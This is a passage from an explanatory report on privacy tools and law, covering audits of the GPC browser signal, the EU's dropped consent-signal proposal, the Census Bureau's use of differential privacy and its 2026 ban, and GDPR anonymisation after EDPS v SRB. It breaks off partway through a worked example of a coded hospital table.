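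A site's stated policy on GPC is a poor guide to its behaviour. Dawoud and colleagues found no reduction in targeting cookies at 39 per cent of covered sites whose policies claim to honour the signal. They caution that a remaining cookie does not prove a violation, since the law regulates selling and sharing data, not cookies themselves. In an audit, the firm webXray found that Google went on tracking despite the signal in 86 per cent of cases, Meta in 69 per cent and Microsoft in 50 per cent. Microsoft answered that it needs some cookies for operational purposes, and Google that the audit misunderstood its products. But webXray also says that Meta's code never checks for the signal, which a need for operational cookies would not easily explain.

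A few companies cause much of the problem. Dawoud and colleagues found that ten scripts from large advertising providers set more than half of the tracking cookies, and webXray's engineers say slight changes to the companies' code would fix the failures they found. Hausladen and colleagues advise regulators to concentrate on big publishers, which tend to use the same set-up on all their sites.

### Whether the law made the difference

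Nearly the same tool seems to have failed when sites had no legal duty to obey it and worked when they did. The best available test is the audit by Dawoud and colleagues, because they sent both DNT and GPC to the same sites in the same period. On sites covered by the CCPA, GPC cut the targeting cookies set by outside companies' code by 41 per cent and DNT cut them by 8 per cent. On sites the CCPA does not cover, the reductions were 34 and 23 per cent. GPC's advantage was therefore about 33 percentage points where the law required sites to obey it and 11 where it did not, as one would expect if the duty mattered.

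The comparison is rough, though, because the uncovered sites included public bodies and charities, which differ from commercial sites in many ways. When cookies set by the site itself are included, GPC cut targeting cookies by about as much on uncovered sites (56 per cent) as on covered ones (55 per cent). One likely reason is that both groups use the same advertising code and consent software, so a vendor that adapts its product for California changes it elsewhere too. If so, the law protects people even on sites it doesn't cover, and the uncovered sites aren't a clean control group. DNT also cut the total number of targeting cookies on covered sites by 34 per cent, so a voluntary signal still has some effect.

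A law is necessary only for tools that depend on someone else's cooperation. DNT and GPC work only if a site honors the user's request. The ad blocker uBlock stops the browser from loading trackers, and in the same audit it removed 83 per cent of targeting cookies on covered sites without a law requiring sites to cooperate. P3P combined the two approaches, since the browser did the blocking but relied on each site's description of its own practices.

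An enforceable signal also does not make up for a permissive rule. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared tracking in ten countries and found the most in Australia and the United States, where the researchers browsed from California. Both countries let companies track users until the user objects. Countries that require consent before tracking generally had less of it. The legal default probably protects more people than the signal does, because it also covers those who never change a setting.

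### Europe's proposed signal

In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive requires a site to get consent before it stores tracking cookies, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, sets the conditions for valid consent. The EU has no browser signal for giving or refusing that consent, and sites usually ask through banners, often designed to make refusing harder than accepting. The privacy group noyb says that such designs produce consent rates of up to 90 per cent, although only 3 to 10 per cent of people want companies to track them.

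In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88b of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. According to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026), sites would have had to let people give or refuse consent by automated means, such as a browser setting, and to respect the choice once technical standards were ready. Users could still have made different choices for particular sites and purposes. Sites would have had 24 months after the law took effect to comply, and all but smaller browser makers would have had 48 months to build in the signal. Media companies would not have had to obey the signal.

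The advertising industry argued that the signal would hurt businesses that depend on advertising. IAB Europe's *Joint statement Digital Omnibus Article 88b* said that it would stop sites from explaining what users get in return for their data, and would hurt independent publishers most. A study that Google commissioned from Implement Consulting Group estimated that European businesses would lose €40 billion to €50 billion a year in advertiser revenue, because consent rates would fall by at least 60 to 65 per cent. Noyb replied that the study had assumed a single switch for all advertising, which the Commission had not proposed. That is a fair criticism of the figure, but the forecast is still hard to reconcile with the industry's defence of banners, since it implies that most people who now click "accept" would refuse if refusing were easy.

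The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, still had the signal in its draft of 21 May 2026 and had extended it to operating systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026). The draft of 18 June removed it. Noyb named Germany and France among the opponents of the signal, while the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) had urged governments to keep it. In September, 19 groups asked for its return, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google* (Rijo, 2026).

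The Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 confirmed the removal. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the text instead keeps cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive and lists six purposes that need no consent, including measuring advertisements matched to the page rather than the reader. A site must wait four months after a refusal before asking again, down from the six the Commission proposed. There will be fewer banners, but users will still have to refuse one site at a time. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, which had argued that a three-month wait was enough, voted against even this text.

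The European Parliament has yet to take a position on the proposal and could still restore the article. Rudl reports that it should take one in February 2027, but Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that its political groups still disagreed widely in October. Sites can already treat GPC as a refusal under existing EU law, as Zimmeck and colleagues recommend, though Zimmeck helps edit the GPC specification and so has an interest in its adoption. If Parliament succeeded in restoring the Commission's version, browser makers would have until at least 2031 to build in a signal that California requires from January 2027.

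## Differential privacy in the US census

Every ten years, the US government tries to count everyone in the country and publishes the results for areas as small as a city block. Federal law forbids it to reveal anyone's answers. To protect those answers in the 2020 census, the Census Bureau used differential privacy, a method that adds a measured amount of random noise to published figures. Browser signals depend on websites to obey them, but the bureau had the legal duty to protect the answers and ran the tool itself. It could therefore adopt the method without asking anyone outside the government, and its parent department was able to ban it just as easily in June 2026.

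### Title 13 and record swapping

Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code forbids Census Bureau staff to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Like a performance standard, the section requires a result and leaves the method to the bureau, but it provides no way to measure the result. For example, it doesn't specify whether a publication breaks the rule only if a reader can match a name to a record with certainty, or also if the match has a good chance of being right.

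Much of the later dispute was about what the law protects. In *Differential Privacy and Census Data* (2019), Steven Ruggles and colleagues at the University of Minnesota, which distributes census data to researchers, argued that the law protects people's identities and that the bureau was stretching it to cover anything a reader might infer about them. The bureau thought a table breaks the law if a stranger can use it to work out a named person's race.

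From 1990 to 2010 the bureau relied mainly on record swapping. Suppose a Korean couple with one child are the only Asian household on a rural block. The bureau finds another household in the same state with two adults and one child, and swaps the two households' locations in its file before making any tables. Both blocks still show the right number of adults and children. But the tables now place the Korean family in another town, and a reader who finds a lone Korean family on some block can't be sure it lives there.

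Most households' records were not swapped, so swapping protected people mainly by creating doubt about whether a match was correct. The bureau kept the share of swapped households secret because anyone who knew it could judge how much to trust a match. The secrecy also kept researchers from measuring the error swapping added, which is probably one reason few of them complained about it.

### The simulated attack on the 2010 census

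In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that publishing too many accurate statistics about a set of records lets a reader reconstruct nearly all of the records. The Census Bureau had published billions of statistics about the 309 million people in the 2010 census. Its researchers, led by the chief scientist John Abowd, tested whether an outsider could use those statistics to reconstruct the census records.

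The researchers treated each published figure as an equation. If a block has three residents, two of them women, with a median age of 30, only certain combinations of people fit, and every further table rules out more. Software searched for a set of individual records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, that agreed with the published tables. The researchers then compared these records with the confidential originals. According to Abowd's 2021 court declaration, 46 per cent matched exactly, and 71 per cent matched if the age could be wrong by a year.

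The reconstructed records had no names, so the team matched them to commercial databases by block, sex and age, much as Sweeney had matched the governor's hospital record to a voter list. This attached names to 138 million records. When the team checked the names against the census, 52 million were right, or 17 per cent of the population. An attacker with name and age data as good as the bureau's own would have correctly named 179 million people, or 58 per cent.

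Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the bureau's experiment had no control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they invented people with random ages and sexes, placed them on real blocks and gave each the most common race and ethnicity on the block. About 41 per cent of the invented people matched a real resident on every item, against 46 per cent in the bureau's attack. This suggests that most of the bureau's matches were due to chance. An attacker also could not tell the 52 million correct names from the 86 million wrong ones.

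The objection is right about the average, but a guess based on the majority always fails for someone who differs from the neighbours. Abowd and colleagues (2023) studied those people in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. In 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, they found that an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect, at least with ages grouped into 38 ranges. Within such blocks, the attacker could infer with 95 per cent accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who were unlike most of their neighbours. That is about 1 per cent of the population, far fewer than in the bureau's headline figures, but swapping existed to protect this group. The harm remains partly hypothetical, because the bureau ran the attack itself and the attack reveals race and ethnicity, which many acquaintances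 would already know.

### How differential privacy limits disclosure

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition of differential privacy in 2006. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and a program M that adds random noise before publishing a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

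where e is about 2.718. Adding or removing your record can therefore make any published result at most e^ε times more likely. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy-loss budget, and a smaller ε means more noise and more protection. The limit holds whatever the attacker already knows and however powerful her computer is.

Suppose an attacker knows six people over 85 on a block and suspects that a neighbour called Ann is the only other one. The true count is 7 if the attacker is right and 6 if not, so publishing the exact count would reveal whether Ann is over 85. The bureau can instead add a random integer k to the count, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). This satisfies the definition because one person changes the count by at most 1.

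| True count of 7 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the published figure is exactly 7 | 46% | 5% |
| Chance that it is between 5 and 9 | 93% | 22% |
| Chance that it is below zero | 0.02% | 24% |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 14.1 |
| Highest confidence an attacker can reach, starting from 50% | 73% | 52.5% |

Suppose the published figure at ε = 1 is 8. The chance of publishing 8 is 17.0 per cent if the true count is 7, and 6.3 per cent if it is 6. The ratio is 2.7, the most that ε = 1 allows. An attacker who thought Ann was equally likely to be over 85 or not can now be 73 per cent sure that she is. At ε = 0.1 the attacker learns almost nothing, but the figure is also too noisy to help a planner decide whether the block needs a day centre.

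Privacy budgets add up, so ten tables published at ε = 0.1 each use at most ε = 1 in total. An agency can therefore set a limit on total disclosure and divide it among its tables. It can also publish the method and the budget without weakening the protection, which it could not do with swapping. Later calculations on the noisy figures do not use any more of the budget.

### The 2020 system

A census needs more than one noisy count. Its tables have to add up, and nobody wants a block with minus three residents. The bureau therefore built a system called TopDown, which worked in stages:

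1. It counted people by race, ethnicity, voting age and type of housing for the nation, each state, county, tract, group of blocks and block, and added noise to the counts at every level.
2. It found the table of whole, non-negative numbers for the nation that best fitted the noisy national figures.
3. It divided those people among the states so that the states added up to the nation, then among the counties of each state, and so on down to the block.

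The bureau drew the noise from a bell curve instead of the simpler distribution above, which required a small allowance in the definition, set at one in ten billion. It left a few figures exact: each state's total population, and each block's number of housing units and number of prisons, dormitories, nursing homes and similar places. State totals decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, so differential privacy could not move a seat between states.

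The consistency steps introduced their own bias. The count for a block with no Native American residents cannot fall below zero, so noise can only raise it. Because block counts must still add up to the tract's count, the software subtracts people elsewhere, usually from larger groups.

In April 2021 the bureau released test data with a total ε of 12.2. After complaints about accuracy, it raised the budget in June to 19.61, of which 17.14 covered people and 2.47 covered housing units. More detailed files released later used additional budget. Researchers usually describe an ε of around 1 as strong protection. At 17.14, the formal limit allows an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of about 28 million, which is almost no limit in practice.

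That number applies to a hypothetical attacker who makes perfect use of every table at once. The budget for any single table on any single block was much smaller, and Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 method defends against the reconstruction attack that worked on the 2010 tables. The protection therefore seems real, but the evidence for it comes largely from testing, as it would for any other method, and much less from the mathematical guarantee that was the main argument for the technique.

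### Accuracy for redistricting

States use the block figures to redraw electoral districts. Courts expect congressional districts within a state to have almost exactly equal populations, and they use figures on race to judge whether a map denies minority voters a fair chance. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, compared the test data with the 2010 figures. They found that the system tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts, and that maps drawn from its data would probably break the equal-population standard as courts now interpret it. Even with the noise, they could accurately predict individuals' race and ethnicity, mostly from surnames and neighbourhoods.

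Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2021) reported more reassuring results in *Census TopDown*. They found that errors on single blocks largely cancel out when a mapmaker combines thousands of blocks into a district, and that the usual tests for racially polarised voting still worked.

The bureau replied to its critics that the test data used a smaller privacy budget than the final release, and that the 2010 figures were also inexact because swapping had already altered them. It added that it had tuned the system to a stated target, which was that in areas with 500 people or more, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group would be within five percentage points of the counted share at least 95 per cent of the time.

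Later work mostly supports the bureau. In *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the US Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024), several members of the team that had criticised the test data concluded that the final method was about as accurate as swapping. They also found that the errors from both methods were generally no larger than other errors in the census, except in places with small populations, where they could be substantial. Other census errors can be very large. The bureau's follow-up survey suggested that the 2020 census had missed 3.48 per cent of Florida's population, about three-quarters of a million people, for reasons unrelated to differential privacy.

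### Two lawsuits without a ruling on noise

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the bureau from using the new system. In June a three-judge court declined to intervene, and the state later dropped the case. Mapmakers across the country used the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

In September 2025 America First Legal, a law group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, brought a second suit for the University of South Florida College Republicans and others. The plaintiffs challenged differential privacy and imputation, the bureau's way of estimating how many people live in a dormitory or nursing home that does not respond. In *Plaintiffs' motion for summary judgment* (2025) they argued that the two methods together had cost Florida two House seats. Differential privacy can't have cost Florida any seats,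 because the bureau added no noise to state totals.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) did not rule on that question. It dismissed the case on 3 February because the plaintiffs had sued about five weeks too late. They had four years to sue, starting no later than 12 August 2021, and filed on 15 September 2025. Two weeks after the ruling they refiled, concentrating on imputation and this time asking for a nationwide recount of the 2020 census. On 7 July the same court, in its *Opinion & Order* (2026), dismissed that complaint too, because it was late and the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that the court could remedy. The court did not allow them to amend it again.

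The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Loyola Law School's case page, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, filed in October, the Department of Justice asked the Court to uphold the dismissal. The Trump administration has therefore defended the 2020 census in court while banning one of its methods by order. The two positions are compatible because government lawyers relied on deadlines and jurisdiction. As a result, neither case produced a ruling on whether the noise was lawful.

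### The order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce signed Department Administrative Order 216-26, which covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order ranks three ways of protecting confidentiality. *Coarsening* means publishing less detail, by rounding figures, combining groups or giving ranges, and is the preferred method for every product. *Suppression* means withholding figures. The agencies may use it only as a last resort, where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability. *Noise infusion* means adding random values, and the agencies may not use it. The policy may not be interpreted in a way that conflicts with any law.

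The ban covers record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones) as well as differential privacy, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). It therefore rules out the methods of 2010, which some critics of the 2020 system had hoped would return.

The order doesn't apply to data already published or to files that the two bureaus share with each other and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's staff may still use noise in a journal article if they state that the views are their own, and so may outside researchers who work with confidential files in a secure centre.

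The department's stated reason is accuracy. The bureau says noise had raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that the indiscriminate use of noise, even where no law required it, had undermined confidence in the department's products. She did not reply when NPR asked for examples.

Dwork (2026) attacked the order in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that six colleagues also signed. One reader responded with the case of Kiryas Joel, a village of Hasidic Jews in New York State where the 2020 figures list 17 Native Americans. They may be real, or they may result from mistakes on the forms or from the added noise, and nobody outside the bureau can tell which. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who hosted the post, conceded that the method can produce absurd-looking results and that its supporters could have explained this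 better. This is a real drawback, especially for small communities that want to know how many people they have.

Dwork and her co-signers object that the order will make statistics less useful, less private or both. They also allege a political motive, pointing to an explainer by the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, now the White House budget director. In it, the group complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked for it. Publishing that status would be a crime under section 9. At a statistical conference in August, bureau officials denied that the policy had political aims, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

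The explainer shows that some influential opponents of differential privacy wanted something other than accuracy, but not that the secretary did. The process looks worse than the stated reason. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told NPR that such a change would normally start with a plan from experts and a public comment period, and that the order had neither.

Dwork helped invent differential privacy and Abowd brought it to the census, so both have a stake in it. But even critics of the 2020 system have expressed deep concern about the ban, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines points out in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that the trade-off between detail and confidentiality remains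 even when the tools are taken away.

### Four businesses and five totals

Grouping figures can fail to protect privacy even when each published total covers more than one person or business. Dwork and her co-signers illustrate this with a county that has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Two of the four firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, are publicly owned. To protect all four, the bureau publishes only totals that cover two firms.

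Suppose that the North Bend brewery has 12 employees, the North Bend bottler 5, the South Bend brewery 20 and the South Bend bottler 8. A reader sees these totals:

| Published total | Firms it covers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Beer businesses, North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 17 |
| Beer businesses, South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 28 |
| Brewing, whole county | Both breweries | 32 |
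| Publicly owned, whole county | North Bend brewery and South Bend bottler | 20 |

The last two totals add up to 52, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and the two South Bend firms once each. Subtracting the South Bend total of 28 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. Further subtraction shows that the other three firms have 5, 20 and 8. The bureau would also publish a fifth total, 13 for bottling, but the reader doesn't need it.

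An agency could prevent this by withholding the total for publicly owned firms. The North Bend brewery could then have anything from 5 to 16 employees, if every firm has at least one. But the agency has to check each total against every other total it publishes, now or later, and against whatever outsiders already know. That is manageable for four firms but much harder for the decennial census, which covers more than 300 million people in overlapping tables by age, sex, race and place.

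Rounding helps more than grouping but does not solve the problem. If the bureau rounds every total to the nearest five, the table shows 15, 30, 30 and 20, and the reader can work out only that the brewery has between 7 and 13 employees. But she is certain of that range, and each extra total may narrow it. Rounding to five also puts errors of up to 2 into the published totals, while noise at ε = 1 stays within 2 of the truth 93 per cent of the time. An order meant to secure accuracy can therefore replace a random error with a predictable one of much the same size. The Association of Public Data Users argues that modern methods are in many cases more accurate than rounding.

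### Delayed surveys and lost detail

The American Community Survey (ACS), the bureau's large annual survey of households, was the first major product affected. Its one-year estimates normally appear in September, but on 4 August 2026 the bureau announced an indefinite delay. In a letter to the secretary, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, blamed the delay directly on the order. The estimates came out on 29 October, less than three months after the announcement (Census Bureau, *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates*, 2026).

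The harder test will be the estimates for smaller places, which pool five years of answers. The one-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 people, with a shorter supplement for places with at least 20,000, according to the Census Bureau (2026). On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working towards releasing the five-year estimates in January 2027. It plans to move the survey fully to methods that comply with the order by 2029.

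Officials no longer dispute that some data will disappear. At the August conference they confirmed that the bureau would stop publishing entire datasets, according to attendees' notes reported by Talking Points Memo. One official said that small groups have always been the hardest to protect and also suffer most from the protection. The official is right, and this is a good argument against careless noise but a stronger one against coarsening, which hides small groups altogether by merging them with larger ones.

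The Association of Public Data Users gives Kansas as an example, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants and even county figures may be difficult to publish. Schools that use the number of children at each age for planning might get only counts for five- or ten-year age bands. Local officials could apply to use the detailed files in a secure research centre, but few rural counties have the staff for that. These are forecasts, and the bureau has not yet published a full list of the products affected.

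The 2030 census is the most exposed, because the bureau regards census data as the hardest to protect. It plans to release test data in mid-2027. Abowd told NPR that the bureau would have to redesign its redistricting data completely, and that he was "pretty sure" most political mapmakers would find the coarsened version unusable. The government has also proposed dropping the census questions on race and ethnicity, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. The Association of Public Data Users says that the order, which governs how answers are published, has been used to justify removing some demographic questions.

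### Noise without a dispute in Britain and Australia

Other countries add noise to their census tables with much less trouble. For the 2021 census of England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics swapped some households between areas, then made small random changes to some of the figures in its tables. The Australian Bureau of Statistics has randomly adjusted census tables since 2006. Both agencies calculate each adjustment from the records behind the figure, so the same group of people always gets the same adjustment, and users can't average out the noise by requesting a table repeatedly. Both warn users that totals may differ slightly between tables. Australians argued bitterly about privacy in the 2016 census, but the dispute was over the bureau's plan to keep names and addresses for longer.

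The American order would forbid both systems. Neither agency announced a single privacy budget for the whole census, and both kept the noise on each figure small, which may have made the systems easier to accept. Probably more important, electoral boundaries in both countries depend on the number of registered voters, so a parliamentary candidate has little reason to care about noise in the census figure for one street. In the United States, mapmakers draw districts from the census tables, so every party to a redistricting fight has a reason to attack them.

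### The duty after the ban

The order prohibited differential privacy, a compliance method that no statute had ever named, but left section 9 unchanged. The bureau can still meet its confidentiality duty under that section by publishing less detail, at least until that conflicts with other laws. Congress requires the bureau, for instance, to give states the population figures they need for redistricting, and those figures have to be fairly detailed to be useful.

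How well people are protected now depends on what the bureau publishes. If it merges enough groups and withholds enough tables, confidentiality may be as good as in 2020 or better, but the public will get less information. If officials press it to keep publishing detail without noise, protection will be worse. Outsiders will find it harder to judge which has happened, because coarsening does not produce a public ε. The ε of 19.61 was a weak guarantee, but critics could see it and dispute it.

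The ban is also easy to undo, since a later secretary could revoke the order with a signature. But an administration that took office in January 2029 would have only about fifteen months before census day in 2030, too little to test a new system properly. Congress could have prevented such easy reversals by writing a method into law, but changing that method would then have required another law.

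The Census Bureau's statistics on jobs and earnings, produced by the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme, use unemployment insurance records that belong to the states. Some states' data-sharing agreements require noise, so the bureau will keep adding it to these statistics until it and the states have updated the agreements.

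## Privacy-enhancing technologies under the GDPR

Differential privacy is a privacy-enhancing technology (PET), a technique that lets an organisation use data while exposing less of it. The US Commerce Department banned one PET from its statistics, whereas the EU encourages PETs. Europeans disagree mainly about what a company should gain by using one. A company may claim that a PET helps it comply with the GDPR, or that the GDPR no longer applies to its data because of the PET.

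### Duties inside the law and the way out of it

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A *processor* is a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, such as a payroll firm.

Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into a system when they design it and to keep it there while the system runs, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people. It gives pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes) as an example of a suitable measure. Article 32 requires controllers and processors to keep data secure, and lists pseudonymisation and encryption among the measures to consider. The GDPR therefore names these tools without requiring them, which puts them slightly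 closer to incorporation than an ordinary compliance method. Because both articles refer to the state of the art, their requirements should become stricter as the tools improve, whereas HIPAA's list of identifiers has hardly changed since 2000.

Recital 26 puts anonymous information outside the GDPR. A person counts as identifiable if someone could pick them out by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. They guide judges but, unlike the articles, are not binding.

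A company that holds personal data needs a legal ground for each use. It has to tell people what it does with their data, give them copies on request, often delete the data if they ask, and report serious leaks. It may send the data outside Europe only under certain conditions. These duties don't apply to anonymous data. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's note, calls anonymisation a crucial tool because the simplest way to manage the burden is to handle less personal data.

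That is sensible advice when the data really are anonymous. But a company that codes its records well and accepts that they are still personal gains only a better chance of passing an inspection. If it persuades a regulator that the same records are anonymous, it escapes every duty just listed, so companies have a strong reason to overstate what a tool does.

### Three tools and what they leave exposed

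Pseudonymisation is the simplest of these tools. A hospital, for example, replaces each patient's name with a random code and locks away the list that connects codes to names. Anyone who sees only the coded records will find it harder to tell whose they are, but the hospital can reverse the process at any time.

Federated learning trains an AI model without collecting the data in one place. Suppose five hospitals want a model that reads X-rays. Each trains a copy on its own scans and sends only the changes in the model's settings to a coordinator, which averages them and sends back an improved model for the next round. The scans never leave the hospitals, though a skilled attacker can sometimes extract details of individual patients from the changes or from the finished model.

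Computation on encrypted data lets one company do calculations for another without seeing the figures. Suppose a clinic wants a cloud company to add 12 and 20. The clinic hides 12 by adding a secret 100 and hides 20 by adding a secret 300. The cloud company adds 112 and 320 and returns 432, and the clinic subtracts 400 to get 32. Homomorphic encryption does the same job with far stronger ciphers, but the calculations take much longer than on unencrypted data.

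Each of these tools hides data from some people and leaves them readable to others, so whether the data are "anonymous" depends on whose knowledge counts. European regulators and judges argued about that question for more than a decade.

### The 2014 opinion

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the committee of national regulators under the law that preceded the GDPR, published an opinion on anonymisation techniques. It set three tests: whether someone could still single out one person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer a fact about a person from the data. Pseudonymised data failed all three.

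The regulators also considered an extract with the names removed to be personal data still if the controller keeps its original records. Most organisations keep them, so on this reading hardly any could share detailed individual records as anonymous data, however little the recipient could learn from them.

The Court of Justice of the EU moved towards a more practical test in *Breyer* (2016), a case about the internet addresses that German government websites recorded. It held that the addresses were personal data for the website operator because the operator had legal means of getting the matching names from other parties. Regulators stressed that the court had taken into account information held by others, and their critics replied that it had done so only because the operator could realistically obtain that information.

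### EDPS v SRB

The next big case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 the SRB wrote off the investments of shareholders and some creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and transferred the bank to Banco Santander. It then asked the consulting firm Deloitte whether those investors would have done better in an ordinary insolvency, and invited the investors to comment on Deloitte's answer.

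Investors had to prove their identity and holdings before they could comment, and 2,855 of them sent 23,822 comments through an online form, which gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments could not see the identity documents or the key to the codes. Most comments were duplicates. In June 2019 the SRB used a secure server to send Deloitte the 1,104 comments about Deloitte's valuation. Only the SRB could connect a code to a name, and it kept the codes so that it could prove in court, if necessary, that it had considered every comment.

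Some investors complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices EU institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that the notice did not need to mention Deloitte because the coded comments were not personal data for Deloitte. The EU's General Court sided with the SRB in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the comments did relate to their authors, because a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to whoever holds it, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). But the Court rejected the EDPS's claim that coded data are always personal for everyone. Under the full judgment, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the comments might not be personal for Deloitte if it could neither undo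 the coding nor identify the authors in any other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.

The SRB still lost on the point that had started the case. It had to name the recipients when it collected the comments, and at that moment it could identify everyone who had commented. It therefore should have mentioned Deloitte, whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The Court sent the remaining issues back to the General Court. The SRB falls under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR, so the ruling applies to companies too.

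*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) calls the result a Pyrrhic victory for the regulators, who won the appeal but lost on the principle, and notes that the Court set no clear standard for which protective measures are good enough. The regulators had feared that companies would use coding to take data outside the law and then share, publish or export them freely. The Court answered that coded data become personal again if they reach someone who can identify the people in them. This resolves the legal point but relies on somebody noticing when the data move.

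The Court's second condition may be hard to meet. A comment can identify its author without naming her, for example if she writes that she put her late husband's pension into the bank on the advice of its branch in a small village. In Wen and Li's experiment, AI agents named nearly half of the people behind a set of fictional interviews, which suggests that free text is becoming less effective at hiding people's identities. The ruling concerned comments that Deloitte received in 2019, when this kind of search needed much more human work. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), from a law firm, nevertheless welcomed the ruling as good for innovative uses of data, including training AI models.

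### The EDPB's draft guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, had supported the EDPS in court and now had to rewrite its advice. It adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace the 2014 opinion, but controllers who relied on that opinion need not repeat their assessments.

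The draft accepts that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. It keeps three tests in a revised form:

- *No Record Isolation*: no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- *No Linkage*: nobody can match a record to other data about the same person.
- *No Inference*: nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about one identifiable person that could affect that person and that general knowledge would not have supported.

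The EDPB suggests checking whether a conclusion depends on someone's data by producing the dataset again without that person's record and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, but the EDPB does not set a value for ε.

Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. If they fail one, the organisation has to assess whether the failure would really let someone identify a person. It can apply the tests in two ways. In the *simplified approach*, it ignores differences between the people who might see the data and assumes that any of them could use any known means of identification. In the *contextual approach*, it considers what each likely holder knows and could do. The simplified approach is easier and more cautious, but the contextual approach follows the legal standard more closely.

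The draft puts several limits on the contextual approach. A company should not assume that nobody would bother to identify people. A recipient's contractual promise not to identify them helps, but it does not count as a legal ban. Companies must also consider hackers and rogue employees who could plausibly get the data. If one person in a dataset is identifiable, the controller must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the parts separately. The EDPB adds that known identification techniques are rarely too expensive and that AI agents will probably make them cheaper.

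An attack counts as identification, however, only if the attacker can be reasonably confident of the result. The EDPB gives the example of someone who works out the salaries of a large workforce and gets one right but cannot tell which, and so has identified nobody. Ruggles and Van Riper made the same objection to the Census Bureau's attack on its 2010 tables, though the EDPB would presumably still find identification in the census blocks where an attacker could confirm the match.

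### One table in several hands

Suppose a hospital sends this invented table to an independent research institute and keeps the list that connects the codes to names.

| Code | Sex | Born | Postcode area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7F3 | Woman | 1951 | 40 | Asthma |
| 91C | Woman | 1951 | 40 | Diabetes |
| B2E | Woman | 1951 | 40 | Asthma |
| 05D | Man | 1968 | 41 | Epilepsy |
| E47 | Man | 1968 | 41 | Epilepsy |
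| 3A1 | Man | 1968 | 41 | Epilepsy |

The table is personal data for the hospital because the hospital can look up every code. The hospital needs a legal ground for sending the table and must tell the patients that the institute will receive it. The coding helps the hospital meet Articles 25 and 32 but does not release it from any duty.

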